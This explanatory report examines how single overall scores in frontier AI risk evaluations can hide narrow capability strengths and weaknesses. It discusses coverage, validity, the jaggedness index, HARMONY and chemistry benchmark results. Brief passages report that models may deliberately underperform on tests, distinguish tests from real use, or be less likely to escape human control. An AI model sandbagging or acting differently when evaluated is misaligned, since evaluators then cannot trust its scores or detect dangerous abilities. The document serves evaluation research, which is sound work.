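# Narrow strengths and weaknesses that overall AI risk evaluations can miss

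## What an overall score says about risk, and what it can hide

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers and government institutes run risk evaluations to test whether these models have abilities that could help cause serious harm. The evaluations usually cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks, and AI research that a model does on its own, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), which describes practice among large AI developers.

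Much of this testing relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare models. A benchmark often produces an overall score, one number that combines the results from many questions. But biology, chemistry and cybersecurity each consist of many narrow subdomains, such as naming molecules within chemistry, and a model may not be equally good at all of them. A model's capability profile is the list of its scores in each subdomain. A capability gap is a large difference between a subdomain score and the overall score. The gap is a narrow strength if the subdomain score is well above the overall score, and a narrow weakness if it is well below.

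Gaps like these are common. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) described the abilities of leading systems as "jagged". Systems that could answer expert-level questions in mathematics and science still had trouble counting the objects in an image or recovering from basic errors in long tasks. Newer models may no longer have these problems, but there is reason to expect some unevenness to last. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that training favours skills that are easy to validate, such as coding, so some abilities improve faster than others.

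### From a score to a decision

A risk threshold is a level of ability at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. It can be defined in words rather than as a percentage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, defines its tiers by what a model could help someone do. One tier in the biological and chemical category begins where a model gives meaningful help to people with only a basic technical background. Before deployment, OpenAI runs a set of tests as stand-ins for the tiers, with levels of performance, fixed in advance, that indicate a model may have reached the next tier. A low result can help rule that tier out, but a high result does not establish that the model has reached it, so OpenAI then weighs other evidence, such as testing by human experts. Because a low score can end the inquiry, the most damaging error is a score that is low for some reason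 other than a lack of ability.

Broad scores also help developers decide which models to assess closely. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers typically skip the full assessment for models they expect to stay well below the frontier on broad indicators such as general reasoning benchmarks. They may also clear a new model because it scores consistently lower than an older one already judged safe. This is reasonable because broad abilities tend to correlate with specialised ones, and automated benchmarks take days while closer testing can take weeks. But the Forum notes that two models can perform similarly on general tests even though one has improved in a narrow area that matters for risk.

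To interpret a score, readers also need an expert baseline, which is the score of human specialists on the same test. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), explains that a baseline shows whether 10% is a strong result or a poor one. Each line of a capability profile needs a baseline too. If specialists score 90% in nine subdomains and 12% in the tenth, then a model's 10% in the tenth probably reflects hard questions more than a weak model. Baselines also depend on test conditions, such as how much time the specialists had and whether they could look things up.

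Elicitation means the prompts, tools, time and attempts that evaluators give a model so that it shows what it can do. Poor elicitation lowers scores, and there is no reason to expect it to lower them all equally. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so refusals should cluster in the subdomains that risk evaluations test, and an automatic grader can mistake a refusal for ignorance. Some developers therefore keep versions with fewer refusals for testing. Models may also underperform deliberately. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which means that dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do.

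### Three ways a gap goes unseen

A blind spot is a capability gap that matters for risk but that an evaluation does not reveal. A blind spot arises when the evaluation does not test the subdomain, tests it with too few questions, or hides the result in an average.

An evaluation's coverage is which subdomains it tests and how many questions it asks about each. Coverage often depends on which questions are easy to get. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences, and found that 12.3% took their questions only from datasets that were easy to get. One example in the review is a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark built from that exam would be labelled "mathematics" but would not predict how well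 a model handles larger numbers, which language models struggled with.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a decision to grade automatically can draw evaluators towards abilities that a machine can score easily. Together with the earlier point about training, this suggests that the same preference for checkable work shapes both what models learn and what evaluators test. If so, the tested subdomains may tend to be the ones where a model is strongest, and the overall score would overstate the model's ability in the others. This is at most a tendency, because a model can also have a narrow strength in an untested subdomain.

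A subdomain with too few questions is harder to notice than one with none, because it still appears in the results. Suppose a subdomain has five independent questions, and the model would answer half of a very large set correctly. The model will score 80% or more on those five about 19% of the time, and 20% or less equally often. Confidence intervals would show how imprecise a five-question score is, but only 16.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Developers sometimes reduce the number of questions further to save effort. The Frontier Model Forum describes a practice of starting with a subset of a large benchmark and running the rest only if the first results come close to areas of concern. A random sample of 100 questions will estimate the overall score fairly well but may include only two or three questions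 from some subdomains.

In the remaining case, the evaluator asked enough questions and has the results, but the published number hides them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) makes a related point, that some faults in a benchmark are visible only when readers can see each question and how models did on it. This kind of blind spot is the easiest to fix, because the evaluator only has to publish existing results, without new testing. The risk is also common, since 61.2% of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues define what they measure as a composite of several abilities. The reviewers recommend measuring each component separately, though they allow that a combined measure can be useful where no single one is adequate.

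### Two invented profiles

Suppose a test has ten subdomains, each worth a tenth of the overall score, and a rule requires stronger safeguards for a model once its overall score reaches 60%.

Model A scores 40% in nine subdomains and 95% in the tenth. Its overall score is (9 × 40 + 95) / 10 = 45.5%, which is below the 60% threshold. Even a perfect score in the tenth subdomain would raise the average only to 46%, and reaching 60% would require a score of 240% there. With these weights, the rule cannot detect a single narrow strength, however large.

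Whether that matters depends on the threat pathway, the sequence of broad stages an actor would have to complete to cause a given harm. Model A is not much use to an actor who needs all ten abilities from the model. But for an actor who already has nine and lacks only the tenth, the relevant number is Model A's 95% on that ability.

Model B has the opposite shape: 85% in nine subdomains and 10% in the tenth. Its overall score is (9 × 85 + 10) / 10 = 77.5%, comfortably over the threshold. Now suppose that a task needs all ten abilities as independent steps, and read each score as the chance of getting that step right. The chance of completing the task is the product of the ten:

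0.85⁹ × 0.10 ≈ 0.023, or about 2.3%.

So a model can score 77.5% overall and have almost no chance of finishing the chain, partly because the chain is long and partly because of the weak step. A model that scored 77.5% in every subdomain would have the same overall score and would finish about 7.8% of the time.

The calculation makes three assumptions. First, it treats a test score as a probability of success, but a score of 85% might mean that the model always solves some kinds of problem and never solves others. Second, it treats the steps as independent. If success on one step makes success on the others more likely, the chance of finishing rises, but not above 10%, the success rate of the weakest step. Third, it allows only one attempt per step. An agent, meaning a model that works through a task in many steps using tools and feedback, may notice a failure and try again. Ten independent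 attempts at a step with a 10% success rate succeed at least once about 65% of the time, provided that the agent can tell success from failure and that failed attempts do little harm.

The assumption that matters most for risk is that the model works without help. If a person with the right training, or an ordinary piece of software, does the tenth step reliably, the chance of finishing rises tenfold to 0.85⁹, about 23%, although the model and its score have not changed. A narrow weakness is therefore reassuring only if help with the missing step is hard to get elsewhere. CSIS describes this as a ladder. An actor already has some rungs, such as expertise, money or equipment, and AI supplies some of the missing ones, so the same model creates different levels of risk when used by a novice, a trained expert or a state. The help can also come from a second model. The Frontier Model Forum notes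 that evaluators typically test models one at a time and may miss what two models with complementary strengths could do together.

Test theorists recognized the problem with averages long before language models existed. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), the psychologist Samuel Messick discussed a test that places students in either remedial algebra or calculus. A total score lets strong performance on some algebra skills make up for weak performance on others, whereas a minimum for each prerequisite skill does not. His general rule was that scoring should follow what is known about how the underlying abilities combine. Applied to AI risk, if an actor lacks one ability, the relevant score is the model's score for that ability. For a chain of necessary steps with no outside help, it is something like the product of the scores for each step. An average fits neither case, and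 measuring how uneven a model's scores are would not by itself show which case applies.

### Content validity

In the theory of testing, coverage is called content validity, the degree to which a test's items represent what the test claims to measure. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, wrote that a tester establishes it by showing that the items "are a sample of a universe in which the investigator is interested". The tester ordinarily defines the universe of possible items and then samples from it systematically.

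Messick added that a test's questions should be relevant and should also cover all the important parts of its domain. Every question on a biology test can be about biology while the test leaves out half the field, a failure he called construct underrepresentation. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies this idea to the question of whether an AI evaluation covers the full scope of an ability or only the part that is easy to measure. A test with good content validity can still hide narrow strengths and weaknesses by averaging them into one number, which is why Messick treated scoring as a separate aspect of validity.

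How much content validity matters depends on what someone wants to conclude. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) says more generally that evaluators can prioritize the kinds of validity evidence most critical to a given claim. People use a ranking to conclude that one model is better than another. The evaluation leaves out the same things for both models, so if the models have roughly the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses, the omissions affect both about equally and don't change their order. If the order is wrong, someone picks a slightly worse model.

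Clearing a model after a risk evaluation means concluding that it lacks the abilities that would call for stronger safeguards. A single such ability would make that conclusion wrong, and it may be in a subdomain that nobody tested. Adding questions in other subdomains would not help find it. The Frontier Model Forum observes that developers may prefer to test too many models, since missing a harmful ability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

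Developers sometimes use a ranking as a risk evaluation, which can miss a narrow strength. Suppose a developer has judged an older model safe to release, and that model scores 50% in all ten subdomains. Model A scores 45.5% overall, so a developer comparing overall scores would clear it, even though it is 45 points ahead in one subdomain. Requiring lower scores on several benchmarks, as in the Forum's example, would catch this only if one of those benchmarks measured that subdomain separately.

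Content validity is also harder to achieve here than in a school exam. Cronbach and Meehl noted that it depends on accepting a chosen universe of content as the definition of what one wants to measure. A curriculum defines that content for an algebra test. Nobody has an equivalent list for "abilities that could help cause serious harm", so evaluators have to construct one from threat pathways and expert judgement, and the experts can be wrong about which stages of a pathway are hard. Evaluators also have limited resources, and Messick described a conflict between depth and breadth in tests built from long, realistic tasks. An evaluator who replaces a hundred short questions with five such tasks learns more about those five but has few resources left to cover the other subdomains.

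## Two proposed measures of uneven ability

Comparing two models' full capability profiles is hard because they cover dozens of subdomains. Two research groups have each proposed a single number for how uneven a model's results are. A group at Google DeepMind compares the model with people on each task. A group at Johns Hopkins University checks how well a benchmark's overall score describes the model's performance in its subdomains.

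### The jaggedness profile and index

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) proposed a formula for jaggedness in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. Until then, people had mostly used "jagged" as a loose description. Nobody is equally good at everything, so they compare the model with a group of people and count it as smooth if it does well and badly at the same things as the group. The group can be a representative sample of adults or a sample of experts. Morris and colleagues think experts may be more useful where safety is at stake, such as expert programmers for cybersecurity.

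For each task, take the model's score x, the group's mean μ and the group's standard deviation σ, which measures how widely people's scores spread around the mean. Then

z = (x − μ) / σ

A z-score of 2 means that the model is two standard deviations above the human average. The next step is to clip the extremes. Any z-score above a limit C becomes C, and any below −C becomes −C:

z′ = max(−C, min(C, z))

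Morris and colleagues use C = 3 as their example. The list of clipped z-scores is the model's jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of that list across the N tasks:

J = √[ (1/N) × Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ]

Here z′ᵢ is the clipped score on task i and z̄′ is the mean of the clipped scores. J is 0 if the model's lead or deficit relative to people is the same on every task, so a uniformly terrible model also gets a 0. J reaches its maximum, C, when half the scores are at the upper limit and half are at the lower. Subtracting the previous generation's J from the new one's shows whether models are becoming more or less even.

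The result depends heavily on which tasks go into the profile. Morris and colleagues discuss cognitive abilities, practical skills and deployed impacts as possible sources of tasks.

Cognitive abilities are categories from psychology, such as memory and reasoning. Standard theories have ten to twenty of them, which is few enough to read at a glance. The drawbacks are that a list based on human psychology may leave out abilities that people don't have, and that nobody has shown that high scores on tests of these abilities carry over to practical work. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), also from Google DeepMind, took this approach further with a list of ten faculties, from perception and attention to problem solving and social cognition. None of the ten is a subject such as chemistry. Factual knowledge falls under memory and its use under problem solving,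 so a much broader score would hide a narrow strength in one branch of chemistry.

Practical skills, such as coding or writing, are easier to connect with existing benchmarks and with decisions about what a model is good for. But lists of these skills can be very long. One American occupational database has 232 work activities, and its European counterpart has about 14,000 skills. There may be no principled way to decide what to leave out of a shorter list.

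Deployed impacts are what customers do with models. Measuring them is useful for economic policy, but Morris and colleagues note that this measure lags behind events by definition. It therefore comes too late to inform a decision about whether to release a model. Practical skills seem the best fit for risk evaluation, because evaluators can define a skill as narrowly as a threat pathway requires.

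### Two Gemini models on two tests

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two of Google's older models. Its mathematics test is the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a 15-question contest for school students. Its visual reasoning test is ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids and applies it to a new one.

| | Human mean | Human standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | z-score | Gemini 3 Pro | z-score |
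|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Visual reasoning | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |
| Mean z-score | | | | 0.49 | | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index | | | | 1.50 | | 0.91 |

With two tasks, the index is half the distance between their z-scores. It fell by 0.60 from one model to the next because visual reasoning improved much more than mathematics.

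The paper presents these figures as an illustration of the method and leaves proper measurement to later research. That caution is warranted because the human baselines aren't comparable. Students have to do well in earlier contests to sit the AIME, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score of 1.99 is relative to students who are already good at mathematics. The visual reasoning baseline comes from *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024), which recruited participants online through Amazon Mechanical Turk and gave most of them five puzzles each, with three attempts per puzzle. A jaggedness index built from these two numbers partly measures the difference between contest students and online workers.

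The 22.8% is also unsuitable for ranking a model among people. LeGris and colleagues calculated a success rate for each puzzle and then took the standard deviation across puzzles, so the figure describes how much the puzzles differ in difficulty. Morris and colleagues treat it as the spread between people when they conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro's visual reasoning is at about the level of the bottom 16% of humans. Individual participants' results were far more spread out, with 33.8% solving every evaluation puzzle they tried and 16.7% solving none.

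The results also depend on how many human attempts are counted. On their first attempt, people solved 47.8% of the puzzles, with a standard deviation of 23.2%. Against that baseline, Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score would be −0.29 instead of −1.02, and its index would be 1.14 instead of 1.50.

Finally, both tests have a maximum score. A perfect 15 in mathematics gives a z-score of 2.50, and 100% in visual reasoning gives 1.57. A flawless model would therefore have an index of 0.47, although neither test could detect a weakness in it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-score could rise by only 0.51 in mathematics but by 2.59 in visual reasoning, so a much better successor was almost certain to look more even.

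### What clipping hides

Clipping prevents one task from dominating the rest of the profile. Without it, the z-score can become enormous or even infinite if people can barely do a task at all. But clipping also understates extreme strengths, which are what a risk evaluation most needs to measure.

Suppose specialists average 50% on some test, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A model that scores 65% has a z-score of 3, and one that scores 90% has a z-score of 8. Clipping at C = 3 gives both models a 3 in their profiles. If each also matches the specialists' average on nine other tasks, both have an index of 0.90. Without clipping, the second model's index would be 2.40.

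A recorded value of 3 is high enough that an evaluator who reads the profile would still notice the strength, but clipping hides any growth beyond that point. If a developer's next model moves from 65% to 90% on this test and changes nowhere else, the trend in J is zero. If its other scores also improve, J falls, and the model's abilities appear less uneven even though the most extreme one grew the most.

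Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the ceiling is "somewhat arbitrary". They suggest tying it to a human level, such as the 99th or 99.9th percentile (z-scores of about 2.3 and 3.1 if people's scores are normally distributed). This would make the ceiling easier to explain but would not remove it. They also mention using the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of scores from their median, which is less sensitive to outliers.

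Burnell and colleagues use the share of people a model outperforms. This avoids assuming a normal distribution, but it too has a ceiling, of 100%. The result depends on who is in the sample. They propose sampling adults with at least an upper secondary education, but a model could beat 99% of such adults on a specialist biology test and still be worse than the average biologist. They warn that even a representative sample is unlikely to capture the full range of human ability.

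The simplest remedy for clipping is to print the raw score and the unclipped z-score next to the clipped one.

### Floors and peaks

Developers use safety frameworks to look for peaks in dangerous abilities. Morris and colleagues argue that evaluators should also track the floor, the general level of ability that the peaks rise above.

They expect a higher floor to make new peaks more likely, because specialised skills build on general ability. They also point out that complex harmful acts usually require reasoning, coding and subject knowledge together, so a model with one high peak and a low floor may be unable to carry out a long plan. They even suggest that a jagged model could be less likely to escape human control than a smooth one, because it would keep needing people to fill its gaps.

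But the floor isn't enough by itself, because someone who tracks only general ability could miss a sudden peak, such as a jump in the ability to find software vulnerabilities before power grid operators or banks have strengthened their defences. Morris and colleagues also describe a "Golem Problem", in which a system is superhuman in a narrow area but lacks the common sense to operate safely. It might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences.

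J is therefore hard to use as a safety signal, because both a fall and a large rise can be warnings. Between the two Gemini models, J fell while the lower of the two z-scores rose from −1.02 to 0.47. That fall is a warning if a rising, smoother floor makes complex plans more feasible. A large rise in J may mean that one ability is moving further ahead of the rest. An evaluator has to look at the profile to know which of these has happened. The paper also gives no formula for the floor, which could reasonably mean the lowest score in the profile or something closer to the average.

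The case for tracking the floor seems much stronger when a model acts alone than when a person misuses it. A person who already has the other abilities a task requires may need only the model's peak ability. Morris and colleagues similarly expect jagged systems to complement human workers, whose skills are valuable where the system is weak. So far there is little evidence either way. Morris and colleagues support the link between floors and future peaks with an argument, and they call for empirical research on how jaggedness relates to real risks.

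Morris and colleagues also discuss some opposing views. Information about jaggedness might confuse ordinary users more than it helps them. It may be more useful to measure the whole deployed system, including its tools and interface, than the model alone, since a calculator or search engine can make up for a model's weakness. Jaggedness might also be temporary, if a sufficiently advanced system could learn whatever it was bad at. Morris and colleagues doubt that it is temporary, but reply that monitoring would be worthwhile in the meantime even if it were.

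The word "jaggedness" also has no agreed meaning. *GENSTRAT* (2026), a study of language models playing strategy games, uses "local jaggedness" for how far a model's results on individual games depart from a smooth trend across games. That measure was only moderately repeatable. Two rankings of nine models, each calculated from a random half of the data, had a correlation of 0.57, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Random error in subdomain scores looks like unevenness, so any measure of unevenness has this problem to some degree.

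### HARMONY

*The Flaw of Averages* (Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi, 2025) proposes a measure called HARMONY, which doesn't use human scores. It is meant to show whether a benchmark's overall score fairly represents a model's results across the benchmark's own subdomains. The paper's example is a biology benchmark that covers microbiology, animals and plants. If most of the questions come from one of these areas and a model is good only at that area, the overall score will make the model's knowledge of biology look broader than it is. HARMONY is a number between 0 and 1, and a high value is supposed to mean that the overall score is representative.

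To calculate it, one first needs subdomains. Human labels may be missing or too coarse, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues find groups of questions from the model's own behaviour. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. For each question, they average these probabilities over the positions in the correct answer. They then compare two questions, with averaged distributions p and q, as follows:

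S = exp( −(τ/2) × [D(p‖q) + D(q‖p)] )

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and τ adjusts for the typical size of the differences. S is 1 if the model's predictions for the two questions are identical, and it approaches 0 as they diverge. A clustering algorithm then groups the questions using S, trying every number of groups from 2 to 20 and keeping the number that gives the tightest, best-separated groups.

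Suppose this produces k subdomains. Subdomain i contains a share wᵢ of the questions, the model's accuracy in it is aᵢ, and the overall accuracy is m. A kernel, which is a function that turns distance into closeness, gives each subdomain a value:

Kᵢ = exp( −((aᵢ − m)/b)² )

This is 1 if the subdomain's accuracy equals the overall accuracy, and it falls quickly as they move apart. The bandwidth b controls how quickly. It is 1.4826 times the median absolute deviation of the subdomain accuracies, with a minimum of 0.02, or two percentage points. Each subdomain then receives a share of the total:

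pᵢ = wᵢKᵢ / Σ wⱼKⱼ

HARMONY is the entropy of these shares, a measure of how evenly they are spread, divided by its largest possible value:

H = −(1/log k) × Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

H is 1 when all the shares are equal and close to 0 when one subdomain has nearly everything.

### Testing the method

Groups that an algorithm finds in a model's behaviour might not match anything a person would recognise. To check, Uzunoğlu and colleagues built RedundantQA, a test set of questions on biology, economics, history and popular culture. Each question comes with two paraphrases that have the same answer and two lookalikes that share its wording but have different answers. Their similarity measure correctly matched 77.7% of the paraphrases and mistakenly matched 2.1% of the lookalikes. A common alternative, which compares numerical representations of the text made by the small language model MiniLM, matched 54.1%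 of the paraphrases and 21.1% of the lookalikes.

They then created versions of several benchmarks with known subdomains and different degrees of imbalance. They calculated HARMONY from the true subdomains and again from the ones their method had found, and the two results had a correlation of 0.869 across all versions. This is good evidence that the clustering recovers ordinary subject boundaries well enough to estimate HARMONY. It doesn't show that the clusters match the stages of a threat pathway, and with at most 20 groups, a large benchmark's narrowest subdomains may be merged into larger ones. The method can divide the groups further, but each would then have fewer questions.

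The clustering also requires a model's output probabilities, which developers of closed models may not provide, so Uzunoğlu and colleagues tried fixed groups made with MiniLM from the text alone. The resulting HARMONY values correlated at 0.897 with the originals but differed from them by 0.109 on average. With fixed groups, an outside evaluator needs only the model's score in each group.

The main study covered 19 multiple-choice benchmarks and 36 open models from five families. None of these models is a frontier model today. HARMONY differed widely between benchmarks, and benchmarks with a low average HARMONY also tended to vary more from model to model. HARMONY tended to fall as models grew in the Qwen and Llama families and to rise in the Gemma and OLMo families, so one can't assume that scaling up a model will make its abilities more even.

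### Removing similar questions

If an overall score represents a whole benchmark, removing repetitive questions shouldn't change it much. Uzunoğlu and colleagues tested this by deleting questions that a model treated as very similar to others. They deleted between 5% and 50% of each benchmark, with a larger share deleted when HARMONY was low.

BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, had relatively high HARMONY, and its scores stayed comparatively stable. PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, had lower HARMONY, and its scores shifted substantially, often by a statistically significant amount. So a model's published accuracy on PubMedQA depends partly on how many questions of each type the benchmark happens to include.

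Uzunoğlu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with an equal fraction of questions removed from every benchmark, using fractions from 10% to 50%. This is fairly good evidence that PubMedQA scores didn't move more just because more of its questions had been removed. It doesn't show that the shortened benchmark gives a more accurate score, and the researchers describe the deletions as a diagnostic test, not as a method for building benchmarks.

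The reported subdomain results for individual models show how easily one can mistake noise for a narrow strength. On college physics questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, Qwen3-14B scored 69.6% overall and the smaller Qwen3-4B scored 58.8%. Yet the smaller model scored higher in electromagnetism, by 83.3% to 66.7%, and in special relativity, by 71.4% to 57.1%. The percentages imply that the test had 102 questions, with 6 on electromagnetism and 14 on special relativity, so the smaller model led by one question in electromagnetism and two in special relativity.

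Other gaps in the same results are harder to attribute to chance. Qwen3-8B scored 57.8% overall but only 17.6% (3 of 17) on questions about physical phenomena and their applications. If it had a 57.8% chance of answering each of those questions correctly, it would get three or fewer right about once in a thousand tries.

### The same number for a strength and a weakness

Take four subdomains of equal size in which a model scores 90, 90, 90 and 30%. The overall score is 75%. The median of the four scores is 90%, and their median distance from it is zero, so b takes its minimum value of 0.02. The three high scores are 0.15 away from the overall score and the low one is 0.45 away, which gives kernel values of exp(−56.25) and exp(−506.25). All of these are minuscule, but only their relative size matters. The low-scoring subdomain gets a share of practically zero and the others get a third each,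 so

H = log 3 / log 4 ≈ 0.79

If the scores are instead 30, 30, 30 and 90%, the overall score drops to 45%, but each subdomain is as far from the overall score as before, and HARMONY is again 0.79. A model with a hidden weakness and a model with a hidden strength get the same value, though an evaluator worried about misuse would react to them very differently.

More invented profiles show other limits. The jaggedness index values in the table assume that people average 60% in every subdomain, with a standard deviation of 20 points.

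| Scores in four equal subdomains (%) | Overall score (%) | HARMONY | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 90, 90, 30 | 75 | 0.79 | 1.30 |
| 30, 30, 30, 90 | 45 | 0.79 | 1.30 |
| 90, 90, 90, 80 | 87.5 | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| 91, 88, 90, 30 | 74.75 | 0.00 | 1.29 |
| 90, 90, 30, 30 | 60 | 1.00 | 1.50 |

The jaggedness index also doesn't distinguish a narrow strength from a narrow weakness, since turning a profile upside down leaves its standard deviation unchanged. It does increase with the size of a gap, up to the clipping limit, whereas HARMONY is 0.79 whether the odd subdomain is 60 points below the others or only 10. Uzunoğlu and colleagues say they designed HARMONY to describe how performance is distributed, not how large the differences are. Still, the last two rows are hard to reconcile with the intended reading. Changing two scores by a point or two lowers HARMONY from 0.79 to 0.00,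 because the bandwidth is so narrow that the 88, which is slightly closer to the average than the 90 and the 91, receives nearly the whole share. And a model that scores 90% on half the benchmark and 30% on the other half gets a perfect 1.00, because all four subdomains are equally far from its overall score of 60%, even though that score describes none of them.

These cases are deliberately simple. Real subdomain scores usually vary more, which widens the bandwidth, and the main results average HARMONY over many models, which should reduce the effect of such accidents. But HARMONY is least dependable when computed for a single model, and a risk evaluation usually concerns only one.

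Both measures are also less affected by a single peak as the number of subdomains grows. Model A and Model B from the previous section, with one odd score out of ten each, have a HARMONY of log 9 / log 10 ≈ 0.95. For comparison, Uzunoğlu and colleagues give the Qwen3 models' average of 0.85 on MMLU's college biology questions as an example of a representative score. The jaggedness index for a single task at z = 3, with all the others at zero, is 0.90 if there are ten tasks and 0.30 if there are a hundred.

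### What each measure is for

The jaggedness profile can show where a model is ahead of people or behind them, and J can show whether successive models are becoming more even relative to people. HARMONY is for judging a benchmark. A low average HARMONY across many models is a reason to distrust the benchmark's overall score as a summary. HARMONY doesn't cover subdomains that the benchmark leaves out, so, as Uzunoğlu and colleagues warn, a high value doesn't rule out narrow coverage. They recommend publishing it together with accuracy and regard it as a complement to subdomain results.

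Neither measure weights subdomains by potential harm. Every task counts equally in J, and in HARMONY a subdomain's weight depends on how many questions the benchmark has on it. Suppose a model scores 90% in a harmless subdomain and 30% in one that an attacker needs help with, and a later model has those scores reversed. If the subdomains are the same size and have the same human baseline, both models will have the same J and the same HARMONY.

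## Chemistry: properties, names and molecular structures

Several chemistry benchmarks publish scores for each task, which show where a model is strong or weak rather than just how uneven its abilities are. These scores repeatedly show that models from 2025 knew a good deal about the properties of compounds but had trouble writing their names and molecular structures.

Chemists usually draw molecules, while language models mostly read and write text. The most common text format is SMILES, short for Simplified Molecular Input Line Entry System. Runcie, Imrie and Deane (2026), in *Molecular Representations for Large Language Models*, illustrate it with acetic acid, the acid in vinegar:

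CC(=O)O

Each C is a carbon atom and each O is an oxygen atom. Atoms next to each other in the string share a bond, the equals sign marks a double bond, and parentheses enclose a branch. So this string represents a carbon attached to a second carbon, which has a double bond to one oxygen and a single bond to another. Software fills in the hydrogens. In a ring, a matching pair of digits joins two atoms that are far apart in the text, so C1CCCCC1 is a ring of six carbons.

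A molecule can have many valid strings, depending on which atom the writer starts from. For example, OC(C)=O is also acetic acid. Chemistry software can convert any of these strings into one standard version, the canonical SMILES.

Acetic acid also has a systematic name, ethanoic acid, which follows the rules of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry. "Eth" means two carbons and "oic acid" means the acid group. Someone who knows the rules can work out the structure from the systematic name, or the systematic name from the structure, but has to memorise the common name.

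### ChemIQ

*Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025) introduced ChemIQ, a benchmark that tests whether models can work with molecular structures without chemistry software. A program generated its 816 questions in eight categories, ranging from counting the carbon atoms in a SMILES string to deducing a molecule's structure from its spectra.

Models without extended reasoning, such as GPT-4o, got 3% to 7% of the questions right. Reasoning models, which work through many intermediate steps before answering, got 50% to 57%. The reasoning models scored 95% to 100% on questions about how much each part of a molecule adds to a numerical value, which is mostly arithmetic, but only 29% to 44% on turning SMILES into systematic names.

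Even that was a large improvement, because earlier general-purpose models had scored close to zero on naming. The improvement seems to be real, since GPT-4o got no names right even under Runcie and colleagues' more lenient marking. They accepted any name that a parsing program could turn back into the right structure, whereas earlier tests had required the exact name in a database.

OpenAI's o3-mini had a narrower weakness within naming. It correctly numbered the positions on two kinds of single ring at least 80% of the time, but only about 20% of the time when two rings shared an edge. Each kind of ring had just 20 questions, but a 60-point difference is too large to be due to chance.

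Some of the low scores had little to do with chemistry. In one category, the model had to count the bonds between two marked atoms. When Runcie and colleagues replaced the canonical SMILES with a randomly ordered string for the same molecule, o3-mini's performance dropped by about 40%. The canonical strings in this category always began at one of the marked atoms, so a model could often estimate the answer from the other marked atom's position in the string.

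DeepSeek R1 often did not follow the required answer format. A small program that extracted the answers from its replies raised its score from 24% to 50%, with most of the gain coming from numerical questions and questions on matching atoms between two strings. Without the program, DeepSeek R1's profile would have shown weaknesses that were partly formatting failures.

### ChemInsight

*ChemInsight* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) used much harder questions, mostly in organic chemistry. The benchmark, released in November 2026, has 203 questions in 50 bundles. Ten models answered every question eight times, and each model's score is its average. A program converts SMILES answers to their canonical version and checks for an exact match, and a language model grades the written explanations.

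The overall score, which Hu and colleagues call the scope score, is the share of the 262 available points that a model earns. A second score, for depth, rewards a model for getting through a whole chain of connected questions. It applies to 23 of the bundles. If a model earns S points in a bundle and completes a fraction ω of it, its depth points are

D = 2S × sin³(πω/2)

If a bundle is worth 6 points, a model that completes all of it gets 12 depth points. A model that completes half gets 2 × 3 × 0.354, or about 2.1, which is 18% of the maximum. The formula therefore gives little credit for getting only the easy first steps right.

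Scope scores ranged from 11.6% to 27.8%, and no model scored above 10.7% on depth. The table shows five of the ten models. A question can count towards more than one category, so the points for the six categories add up to more than 262.

| | Points available | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Ring-1T | Ling-1T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising types of reaction | 137 | 21.7% | 7.6% | 10.0% | 5.2% | 0.9% |
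| Generating structures | 172 | 20.2% | 7.8% | 10.6% | 5.1% | 0.3% |
| Calculation and counting | 17 | 54.8% | 27.5% | 37.1% | 25.7% | 29.5% |
| Relating structure to properties | 78 | 39.6% | 45.0% | 42.1% | 31.8% | 32.0% |
| Predicting which product a reaction favours | 46 | 29.1% | 36.0% | 30.4% | 27.5% | 12.4% |
| Thinking in three dimensions | 48.5 | 19.1% | 20.7% | 18.1% | 13.7% | 15.5% |
| Scope score | 262 | 27.8% | 21.5% | 21.2% | 15.1% | 12.2% |
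| Depth score | 524 | 10.7% | 6.9% | 5.9% | 2.8% | 2.1% |

The most striking gap is between Gemini 3 Pro's 54.8% on calculation and its 20.2% on generating structures. But calculation carries only 17 points, which is about 13 questions at the benchmark's average of 1.3 points per question. With so few questions, the 54.8% has a margin of error of roughly 27 percentage points either way. Asking each question eight times doesn't reduce that margin much, because it adds no new questions. The category also barely affects the total. If Gemini 3 Pro had got every calculation question wrong, its scope score would have fallen only from 27.8% to 24.2%.

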